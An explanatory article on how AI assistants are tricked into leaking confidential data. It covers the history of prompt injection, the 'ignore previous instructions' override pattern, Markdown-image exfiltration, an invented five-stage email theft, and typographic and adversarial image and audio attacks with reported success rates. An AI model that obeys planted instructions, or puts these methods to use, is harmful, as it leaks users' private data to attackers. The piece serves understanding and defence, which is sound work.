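# How AI assistants are tricked into leaking confidential data through text and images

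## How an assistant that reads private documents can send them out

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Since 2023 companies have been connecting assistants to email, shared documents, system logs and internal databases, so that an employee can ask what a customer agreed to in March without searching for the message. These connections created a new security problem, because the model reads a stranger's email in the same way as its user's request and may follow any instructions in it. An attacker can use this to make the assistant collect private information and hand it over. Exfiltration is the security term for this unauthorised transfer, and an exit route is any path by which data the model has read can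 reach an outsider.

The attacker needs no password and never logs in to the victim's systems. The weakness lies in how a language model takes its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and only continues that sequence. Software adds the structure of a conversation. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", with special markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

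The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, and the user has often written very little of it. OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models sorts the prompt into five kinds of message. The system message contains the model's identity and the date. The developer message contains instructions from the product's builder and a list of the tools the model may use. The other three kinds are the user's messages, the model's earlier output, and whatever the tools have returned. OpenAI ranks the five in that order when instructions conflict, so text from a tool is supposed to have the lowest priority.

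The model learns to follow that ranking in training, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with an attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and had the database run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

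*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's task as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p the developer's instructions and d the material to work on. The double bar means only that software has joined d to the end of p. In the paper's example, p is an instruction to fix whatever a bug report describes, and d is the report, so anyone who can file a report can write instructions into d.

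Developers use labels, delimiters and warnings to separate text from different sources and show the model which text to distrust. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful but short of "a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label, and that planted instructions succeeded more often the more a model misidentified the speaker.

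### Looking things up, acting, and showing the answer

Three ordinary features turn this quirk of input into a danger for private data.

In retrieval, an assistant searches a store of documents and copies passages into the prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a financial assistant as an example in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. When a user asks about a company's operating cash flow, the system finds the company's quarterly announcements and adds them to the prompt with the question. The user doesn't choose those documents and may never see them.

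A tool call lets a language model use outside software. For example, when a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, a model using OpenAI's format writes a short structured request that names a weather function and the city. The model cannot run the function itself, so the surrounding software runs it, adds the result ("sunny" and 20 degrees) to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the whole text. A language model that acts through tools in this way is called an agent. It may make many tool calls before it answers, and each result becomes part of the next prompt.

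People tend to overlook that displaying an answer can send a message to an outside server. Suppose a traveller asks for three hotels with photographs. The model writes text that includes the web address of each picture, and the browser requests the pictures from the sites that host them. By 2023, attackers were using such requests to get private data out.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

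Prompt injection is an attack in which text or media given to a model contains instructions that redirect it. In the direct form, the attacker is the person using the assistant. This can also expose private data. NIST notes that a user can sometimes extract database rows verbatim just by asking, even though the developer meant the model only to summarise them.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and instead plants instructions in something it will read for someone else. David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter may not be able to see that line. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, states that people need not be able to read the planted text as long as the model processes it.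 Images and audio can also contain instructions, if the model accepts those formats.

The CV trick harms the recruiter, who is the model's own user, and NIST observes that indirect prompt injection often harms the user. In the same way, an attacker can steal a user's private data through the user's own assistant.

### Three conditions for theft

A planted instruction does not by itself lose anybody any data. Simon Willison, a programmer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, set out what else an attacker needs in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

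- access to private data, which is often the reason for installing the tool;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off.

An attacker can steal data this way only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from other people that could contain planted instructions, and can send data out. If it can't send data out, the model can still be misled and may give its user a false summary, but the private data won't leak.

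The conditions are much easier to meet than the list suggests, especially the third. Willison says any tool that can make a web request meets it, whether to call another service, load an image or offer the user a link to click. A mailbox can meet all the conditions by itself, since it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send replies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case in which someone asks an agent to deal with the night's email, and an attacker's message misleads it into finding and sharing bank statements.

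OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides the problem into a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. It does not list private data separately, presumably because an assistant nearly always has some, even if only the conversation itself. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to take a secret from the conversation and pass it to a third party.

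Willison and OpenAI disagree about how likely the attack is to work. Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that meets all three conditions. Nine months later, OpenAI stated that most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. It gave no figures, and the attempts it knows of may not include the most effective ones. It did publish one email, reported to it by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in half of the tests. The three conditions are best read as what makes theft possible. How often it then happens depends on the model, the wording and luck, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

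### A theft in five stages

In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a furniture maker has an assistant that can search her mail and the company's shared files, and can send email. She is negotiating with a timber supplier, and somebody wants to know the highest price her company will pay.

1. The attacker sends her an email that looks like a dull market note on timber prices. Part of it addresses the assistant. She does not open it, and it sits in her inbox for a week.
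2. She asks the assistant what the supplier quoted for the spring order. The assistant searches her mail for messages about timber and prices, and the search returns two: the supplier's quote and the attacker's note. Software copies both into the prompt.
3. The model reads the planted passage and follows it as though it belonged to the manager's request.
4. It calls the file search, finds the negotiating plan, and the company's limit enters the prompt.
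5. It calls the email tool and sends the limit to an address the attacker controls. Then it answers the original question, correctly.

Just before the fifth stage the assembled prompt looks roughly like this, from top to bottom.

| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Instructions to help with the user's mail and files and to be brief; a list of three tools | The assistant's maker |
| The question about the spring quote | The manager |
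| A request to search the mail | The model |
| First search result: an offer of 385 euros per cubic metre | The supplier |
| Second search result: some remarks on timber prices, then a passage that tells the assistant to look up the company's limit and send it to an outside address | The attacker |
| A request to search the shared files | The model |
| An extract from the negotiating plan: go no higher than 410 euros | A colleague |

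The right-hand column is for the human reader. The model receives a label for each part, but the supplier's offer, the attacker's note and the colleague's plan are all labeled as tool output. The senders' names appear only as text in the messages. So even a model that followed its labels perfectly would treat all three as information, and would still have to detect that one of them contains instructions.

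The attack can fail at any stage. The search will miss the planted note unless the attacker guesses what the manager will ask about. The model may read the planted passage and ignore it, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. The negotiating plan may sit in a folder that her account cannot open. The email tool may require her confirmation before it sends anything. A defender can work at any of these points, but blocking the last one is the quickest fix. According to Willison, vendors who fixed reported attacks of this kind usually did so by blocking the route the data took out, which left the model as easy to trick as before.

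The manager only asked an ordinary question and got a true answer. Researchers call an attack that needs nothing more from its victim a zero-click attack. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, made the term familiar.

### Other ways that AI leaks secrets

Press coverage groups several different problems together as AI data leaks, and most remedies for one don't help with the others.

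An employee who pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot for a summary has sent it to an outside company, with no attacker involved. Rules for staff and approved tools address this kind of leak, but they would not have helped the purchasing manager, who was using the tool her employer gave her.

Models can also recite their training data. NIST credits Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration in language models that generate text. They put made-up, easily recognised strings into the training data and worked out how to extract them. Later work found that a model given the opening words of a passage about a person may complete it with an email address or a phone number. These methods extract only what the model memorised before release, so they can't expose a document written last week, but prompt injection can.

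File permissions that are too broad cause leaks inside a company. People Matters, a publication for personnel managers, relayed a Fortune report prompted by a comic sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that she is about to lose her job. Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to open, but old sharing settings and public links often open far more than anyone intended, and an assistant finds in seconds what a curious colleague would have given up looking for. Here the assistant works as designed, and the remedy is to correct the permissions. Broad permissions also make planted instructions more harmful, because an assistant that obeys one can collect everything its user can open.

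Finally, an attacker may have tampered with the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour. In this attack, which NIST calls model poisoning, an attacker offers a ready-made model with a hidden trigger, and a developer builds a product on it. Researchers have shown that such triggers can survive further training by the developer, including safety training. The defence is to be careful about where models come from. Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, works on an untouched model from a reputable supplier.

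## 2022–2023: Text meant as data is obeyed as a command

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to its language model GPT-3, and programmers were building products on it. A translation service could consist of little more than one fixed line asking the model to translate the following text into French. The program added the customer's text to the end of that line and sent the result to GPT-3. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports a 2022 study of GPT-3 and other models of that time, calls the fixed line a "prefix prompt" and describes this arrangement as typical. Programmers thought of the fixed line as the command and the customer's text as material to work on, but GPT-3 received both as a single piece of text.

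### Discovery and naming

The company Preamble found the flaw while testing GPT-3 on classification, the task of sorting text into categories. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received confirmation within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. It kept the flaw private until 22 September. That year, Branch and colleagues at Preamble also tested the attack on GPT-3 and three older models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, by adding a line to the text that told the model which wrong category to choose. According to the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), they tried 40 such examples on each model and found all four models susceptible.

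Other people had the same idea independently. Ten days after Preamble's email, a Twitter user called himbodhisattva asked whether something like SQL injection, "a prompt-injection attack", would work on services built on GPT-3. Few people noticed the question. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted several examples. In the first, GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence included an instruction to ignore GPT-3's directions and write a taunt instead, which it did.

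A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave the attack its lasting name and argued that it was a security exploit, not just an amusing trick, because people were already selling software built this way. Willison also got GPT-3 to print the developer's instructions along with its answer, and thought a carefully written prompt might be some future company's main asset.

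A public demonstration followed within days. A recruitment startup was running a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. On 15 September users discovered that they could tell it what to say, which took no programming skill. They had it threaten the president, accuse a US senator of being a serial killer and reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work and to speak as "we".

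### Firmer instructions

In the same set of examples, Goodside tried warning the model about tricks, which many developers hoped would solve the problem. He added to the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to mislead the model, and that it must ignore them and keep translating. GPT-3 produced the taunt again.

The next day Goodside put the customer's text inside quotation marks in a strict data format to mark where it began and ended. That stopped the original attack, but Brian Mastenbrook soon got past the new format with text that looked like a finished translation followed by a new request. Others suggested using a second model to check the first one's output for signs of an attack. Marco Buono wrote an attack that also included instructions for the checker, and the checker reported no attack.

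These single examples don't prove that warnings never help, and a warning might well lower the share of attacks that succeed. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, explained why that would not be enough. If a defence against SQL injection worked 99% of the time, attackers could keep trying until they found an input that got past it. Anyone who can write a sentence, in any language, can attempt prompt injection. Developers also have to start again with each new version of the model, because it may interpret the same prompt differently.

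### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

In November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of this kind of attack on GPT-3. It covered two types. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes an application print a sentence of the attacker's choosing instead of performing its intended task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print some or all of the developer's instructions.

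Perez and Ribeiro took 35 sample applications from OpenAI's examples page. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024), which reuses these cases, explains that each one places the user's text between a prefix and a suffix written by the developer, either of which may be empty. Perez and Ribeiro put an attack where the user's text would go. Their program, PromptInject, assembled each attack from parts, including a command to ignore what came before, a run of characters to separate the attack from the developer's text, and the sentence the model was meant to print. This let them change one part at a time and count how often the attack worked.

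Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time against text-davinci-002, the newest model tested, when the target was a hateful sentence. The rate rose to 70.0% with a harmless target sentence and fell to 49.3% with a more violent one. Without a separator the rate was 43.6%, and a separator of ten characters gave the best result. Prompt leaking succeeded less often and depended heavily on wording. A plain request for the instructions worked 2.9% of the time, while the best of the three wordings, which presented the copying as part of another task, worked 23.6% of the time.

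Goal hijacking succeeded less often on the older models, at 13.8% on the smallest, text-ada-001, and 30.5% on text-davinci-001, the immediate predecessor of the newest model. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. The mid-sized text-curie-001 was an exception, hijacked less often (23.8%) than the smaller text-babbage-001 (29.5%), and five models from one company are limited evidence for a general rule. But it is plausible that a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following an attacker's.

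The percentages come from short sample prompts and attacks tuned to them, so a company can't use them to predict how often its own product would fail. But they made it hard to dismiss the problem as a few chance successes. Prompt leaking also worked on newer models. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* describes a later test on several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which five handwritten prompts extracted secret instructions more than 60% of the time.

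### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers already knew of a similar attack, SQL injection, and the comparison shaped their early hopes for a fix. In Willison's example, a program looks up a user by pasting a typed name between two quotation marks in a database command. An attacker types a name that contains a quotation mark, followed by a command to delete the table of users. The database treats the attacker's quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as a command, which deletes the table.

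A parameterised query prevents this by sending the name to the database separately from the command. If someone enters an order to delete the table as their name, the database treats it as a name and finds no match.

In September 2022 Willison wished for the same arrangement in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI's text-davinci-edit-001 model already had two such fields, and that instructions in the data field could still take over the model. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

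The separate fields exist only in the surrounding software, and the model reads a single sequence of tokens. A database can keep commands and values apart because SQL's formal grammar determines exactly where a value begins and ends. A programmer who forgets to follow that grammar has made an error and can correct it. The programmer known as glyph made this point to Willison in 2022, adding that prompt injection involves no such error because prompts have no formal syntax.

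The sentence "Send me the figures by Friday" is a command when the user types it, but in an email the user wants summarised, it is information about what a colleague wants. A rule against following any instruction in a document wouldn't work, since people reasonably ask assistants to follow the steps in a manual or answer the questions on a form. The model has to judge each case from context, and an attacker can write that context.

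David C went further in 2025 and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Many security professionals who know web applications assume that prompt injection works the same way and expect a similar fix. Fixes for other classic attacks also separate data from instructions. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory by purpose. Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds the distinction on top of a system that doesn't have it.

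David C prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards a language model as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what it can do when deceived. This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, but the history of SQL injection is also discouraging. SQL injection had a technical fix, which prompt injection lacks, yet attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and safer defaults became normal only after years of breaches.

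### An attacker who never speaks to the model

In nearly all the attacks of 2022, the attacker typed directly into the application. The victim was usually the developer, who might be embarrassed or have a secret prompt exposed. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) showed that attackers don't need to interact with the model directly, and named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

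They listed several ways to deliver the planted instructions. An attacker can publish a web page and push it up the search results, send an email to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or leave a comment in a software package that other programmers use. A victim may also deliver the text by copying it from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The planted text can be short, because the attacker can use it to make the model fetch longer instructions from somewhere else.

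Greshake and colleagues tested three kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Its sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page was open, so they hid instructions in pages stored on their own computers, where the public would not encounter them. The second was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The third was a set of applications they built on GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model, with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and keeping notes. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems.

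| Kind of harm | What they demonstrated | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | The assistant drew out the user's real name and offered a link that contained it | Bing Chat and their own application |
| Fraud | The assistant announced that the user had won a gift card and needed to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The assistant worked harmful links into its answers | Bing Chat |
| Malware that spreads | An email assistant forwarded the planted text to people in the address book | Their own application |
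| Intrusion | The assistant fetched fresh orders from the attacker's server, or saved the planted text in its notes and obeyed it again in a later session | Their own application |
| Intrusion through code | A comment in a package altered the code that the assistant suggested | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The assistant gave false summaries, suppressed a newspaper and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
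| Denial of service | The assistant ran pointless tasks until it timed out, or spoiled its own searches | Bing Chat |

In the test of data theft, the researchers played a user who asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked friendly questions about the user's plans and work. When the user turned out to be a journalist, it asked about pen names. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with a personal code made from that name. Following the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted text instructed the assistant to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but suggested no topic or technique.

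The researchers imagined a government using this attack to identify journalists or whistle-blowers. The attack still required a user who talked freely and clicked on a link. The researchers also described an assistant that could read email, look up personal data and send messages, and could therefore leak data without anyone's help. Microsoft had announced such a product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the researchers could not test it because they had no access to it.

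At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known kind of jailbreak, a prompt intended to get around a model's restrictions. When the same kind of text came from a web page, the assistant followed it. Microsoft seemed to be filtering what users typed and what the assistant replied, but not the material it read.

Greshake and colleagues showed that a wide range of harms was possible, but they did not measure success rates, which they said would be too complex for that study in long, changing conversations. They reported that their planted instructions often worked at the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show this. The attack on GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers informed OpenAI and Microsoft before publishing, although they considered it a grey area whether this counted as a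 new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a model.

### A picture that carries text out

Within two months, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had found a way to extract data from Bing Chat without persuading the user of anything. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains the method, which became the first widely shared way to get data out of an AI assistant. It relies on two ordinary features of the web. Browsers load the images on a page without asking, and a web address can end with extra text, which sites normally use for things like search terms.

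1. The attacker leaves text on a web page, for instance in a comment or an advertisement. The text tells the assistant to include a picture in its answer, and to add private information to the end of the picture's address.
2. A user opens the page and asks the assistant something. The model reads the whole page, including the attacker's text.
3. The model writes its answer in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting. To include a picture in Markdown, the model has only to write out a web address. It writes the attacker's address, with the private information attached.
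4. The chat window turns the Markdown into a formatted page, and the browser immediately requests the picture from the attacker's server.
5. The request contains the full address, so the server now has the private information. It doesn't matter whether a picture ever appears.

The user's browser makes the request, because it loads a picture in the assistant's answer as it would on any other page. The model itself needs no email tool or other means of contacting the outside world.

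In Rehberger's demonstration, the planted text took control of Bing Chat at once, but the assistant added the picture only after two turns of the conversation. It then sent a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret that appeared further down the page. Any page that showed private information next to text written by a stranger was therefore risky. The same method could expose far more in a product that searched the user's mail or files.

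### What the vendors did

Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and on 15 June Microsoft told him it had a fix in place. His earlier attacks no longer worked. He could see that Microsoft had added a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images and other material from. For images, Bing Chat's policy listed four of Microsoft's own addresses. The assistant could still write an answer that included an image from the attacker's server, but the browser would refuse to request it. Rehberger noted that Microsoft might have made other changes he couldn't see.

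This was a much sturdier defence than a warning in the prompt, because the browser applies the rule however cleverly the attacker writes and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Piloting Edge Copilot* (Kokatsu, 2024) describes similar restrictions later used for Microsoft's assistant in the Edge browser, which covered connections, embedded pages and media as well as images.

Rehberger reported the same weakness in ChatGPT on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI classified it as "won't fix". In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, Rehberger objected that the flaw would get a high rating on the standard severity scale, and thanked Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier, an automation company, for acting on his reports. Anthropic had already fixed the flaw in its assistant, Claude, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration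 Vulnerability Fixed*.

OpenAI eventually began checking images before ChatGPT displayed them. It did not use a content security policy, which anyone can inspect, so outsiders could only guess how the check decided that an image was safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that ChatGPT still sometimes loaded images from arbitrary sites, so data could still leak.

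Each product needed its own repair. Microsoft had to fix the same flaw again in Azure AI Playground, a separate service, as Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* recounts. The flaw also appeared in Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot's chat feature. Willison wrote in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that any chat product has this vulnerability if it handles both private and untrusted material and displays Markdown images from any site. GitHub fixed it by no longer displaying images from sites it did not trust.

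Restricting the sites from which images can load blocks only one way of leaking data. Data can still leak through a link that the user clicks, as in the attack by Greshake and colleagues, or through an assistant that can send email. The list of permitted sites can also be too broad. In a case that Willison recorded in January 2026, the contents of private emails leaked through a Google address that an email product's policy allowed.

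## 2023–2024: Instructions hidden in pictures and sound

In the Bing Chat attack, a picture carried private data out of the conversation. During 2023, chatbots also began to accept pictures from users, which gave attackers a new place to hide instructions. A person or filter that checks only the text of an email or web page will miss an instruction inside a picture.

### How a picture or a sound enters the model

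A language model calculates with numbers, so its first step replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for that token. Every later step works on the vectors. A multimodal model, meaning one that accepts pictures or sound as well as text, takes advantage of this. A second network, the encoder, turns the picture into vectors of its own, and a connecting layer converts them to the length that the language model expects. The software then lines them up with the vectors of the text. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, describe the arrangement with a formula that, in simpler letters, reads:

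answer = D( T(text) ‖ E(picture) )

T looks up the vectors for the text, E is the encoder, the double bar joins the two sets of vectors end to end, and D is the rest of the language model, which writes the answer. D receives a single sequence, as it does with text alone. The picture's vectors can influence the answer in the same way as the vectors of the user's question, and nothing in D limits them to describing what the picture shows.

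Models process sound the same way as pictures, but with a different encoder. LLaVA, an openly available model from 2023, uses an encoder called CLIP to process pictures. PandaGPT, another open model, accepts both pictures and sounds. Its encoder compresses a whole picture or recording into one vector, which takes up the space of a single token.

Attackers have used images and sound in two ways. In typographic injection, they put readable text into an image and rely on the model to read it. In adversarial perturbation, they make small computed changes to an image or sound that alter the model's behaviour but that people barely notice, if at all.

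### Text that the model reads in a picture

*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) traces typographic injection to earlier attacks on CLIP, in which a sticker with an unrelated word misled the model about the object underneath. CLIP doesn't follow instructions, so a sticker could only cause that kind of mistake, but chatbots that accept pictures can read whole sentences and act on them.

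Google let users upload pictures to its chatbot Bard in the summer of 2023. That July, *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard* (Rehberger, 2023) showed that Bard followed instructions written on a picture when asked to describe it. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected similar examples in October, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In the simplest example, the picture contained only a line of text telling the model to stop describing it and say hello, and GPT-4V said hello.

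Rehberger demonstrated a data theft that month. He began a private conversation with GPT-4V, then uploaded a cartoon of a robot with the attacker's instructions in its speech bubbles. GPT-4V sent a summary of the conversation to Rehberger's server through a Markdown image, a method he had reported to OpenAI in April. Willison was surprised that it still worked.

Instructions in an image can also be hard for a person to see. Riley Goodside, who had publicised the 2022 attacks on GPT-3, uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked GPT-4V what was written in it. The square contained off-white text instructing the model to say it did not know and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop, and GPT-4V did so.

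Kimura and colleagues measured how often such attacks worked. For each of 500 test cases, they took an image and randomly picked two of its possible tasks, which averaged about 19 per image. They put one task in the user's message and the other in a white margin above the image, after a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instruction. They counted an attack as a success only if the model did only the planted task and got it right.

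The attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time against GPT-4V and 6.6% against Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, but less than 2% against each of three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. The open models were probably protected by being worse at reading text in images, not by being more careful. Across the five models, the attacks tended to succeed more often against those that scored higher on a separate test of reading text in images (a correlation of 0.861, though five models are few). Reading ability doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4V read the planted text accurately but still obeyed it less often than when the same words were typed as text.

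These percentages are approximate because GPT-4 and GPT-4V graded the answers. When one of the researchers checked samples by hand, he agreed with the graders 88.2% of the time on which task the model had answered, but only 69% of the time on whether the answer was correct.

As a defence, Kimura and colleagues also added a line to the system message telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image and answer only the user. The attack's success rate fell from 15.8% to 1.8%. This worked much better than Goodside's warnings did in 2022, but the researchers used only one form of attack and did not rewrite it to get around the new line.

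### Computed changes, from speech recognition to chatbots

Adversarial perturbations are older than chatbots. Researchers had known for years that tiny changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) did something closer to planting a command in a recording. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each, and computed a faint noise for each of the 1,000 pairs that made DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network, output exactly the chosen phrase. On average the noise was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, or transcribe nothing when somebody spoke.

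The attack needed full access to DeepSpeech's weights, and it failed if a loudspeaker played the recording and a microphone picked it up. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made the changes effectively inaudible by hiding them under louder sounds, and checked this with human listeners. Their method still worked every time on full sentences. They also made progress towards attacks that work when played aloud, but only in simulated rooms.

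DeepSpeech could only produce a transcript, so an attacker needed another program to act on it. In a multimodal assistant, the same model processes the sound or picture and determines what the assistant does next.

The attacker's task is an optimisation problem, a search for the best image within certain limits:

min over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of Σ L( M(x + δ, c), y(c) ), summed over all c in C

- x is the original image, stored as numbers for the colours of its pixels, and δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds.
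- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. A small ε means that no pixel moves far from its original colour.
- c is the text that accompanies the image, such as the user's question. The attacker can't know it in advance, so C is a large collection of sample texts, and the same image has to work with all of them.
- M is the model, and y(c) is the output the attacker wants for the text c.
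- L is the loss, which is low when the model considers the chosen output likely and high when it doesn't.

So the attacker looks for the changes within the limit that give the smallest total loss. Someone with the model's weights can calculate which way to adjust each number in the image to lower the loss, and can repeat this many times. The image need not contain any words, since the instruction is only the attacker's choice of what the model will do.

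### Images and sounds that steer a conversation

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried putting readable text in a picture and spoken commands in a recording. Both methods failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, which fits LLaVA-1.5's score of 0.6% in the later test by Kimura and colleagues. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried to make a picture whose vectors matched those of a written instruction. This failed because the picture encoder and the table of text vectors come from different models, and no picture produces vectors close enough to the text's. Optimising the picture to produce the desired output avoided this problem, because the picture only had to have the same effect as the words.

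Researchers demonstrated two attacks on LLaVA-7B and PandaGPT-7B. In one, when asked to describe the input, the model answered with a sentence the attacker had chosen. One altered sound clip made PandaGPT produce a phishing message, even though its encoder reduces the whole clip to one vector.

The other attack, called dialog poisoning, lasted beyond the first answer. The altered picture made the model begin that answer by saying it would always follow a certain instruction. The answer then became part of the next prompt, so the model kept following the instruction. LLaVA went on to talk like a pirate or like Harry Potter, and PandaGPT kept bringing up Italy after being given a sound clip. The models could still give sensible answers to questions about the picture or recording.

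Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot with no connection to the web or to email could still be attacked, because users give it outside material themselves. A voice message, a picture in a marketing email, or the photograph on a job candidate's CV could carry the attack.

The researchers described their experiments as proofs of concept. They gave no success rates and set no limit on the changes, so they used the formula without ε. Some of the altered pictures had visible blemishes. In dialog poisoning, the instruction also appeared in the model's first answer, where an attentive user would have seen it.

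### An image that makes a model leak its context

In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues tested whether an image could make an AI model reveal its context, meaning the text it had received. They imagined the model running a personal assistant that could read private data and send email. The model they tested was LLaVA, with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat as its language model. The image was meant to make it write a complete email command, addressed to the attacker, with the user's text copied into the body.

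The researchers optimised each image on instructions from a public collection of 52,000 and tested it on 1,000 others not used in the optimisation. A test succeeded only if the command was valid and contained the user's whole text. For comparison, they ran an easier attack in which the model had to produce one fixed sentence with a link to a malicious site, whatever the user asked. Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 lets each value change by at most 8.

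| Limit on the change to each colour value | Produces the fixed sentence | Leaks the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The unaltered image never triggered either behaviour. Leaking was harder because the model had to reproduce the command exactly and copy text the attacker had never seen. The dip at a limit of 8 probably comes from the search for an image, since any image allowed at 4 is also allowed at 8.

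Bailey and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls only part of what the assistant sees, such as one picture on a web page that it views as a screenshot. With the patch in a fixed position, a square covering about a fifth of the image made the assistant leak the text 92% of the time, and one covering 7% did so 4% of the time. If the patch could appear anywhere, even one covering four fifths of the image worked only 36% of the time.

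These figures show that a computed image can make a model copy previously unseen text into a command that would email it out. The study tested only whether the model wrote the command, and no email was sent. The "private" text was one instruction from a public dataset, and the model had no mailbox to search. In a real theft, the image would also have to make the model find the right document, which is much harder.

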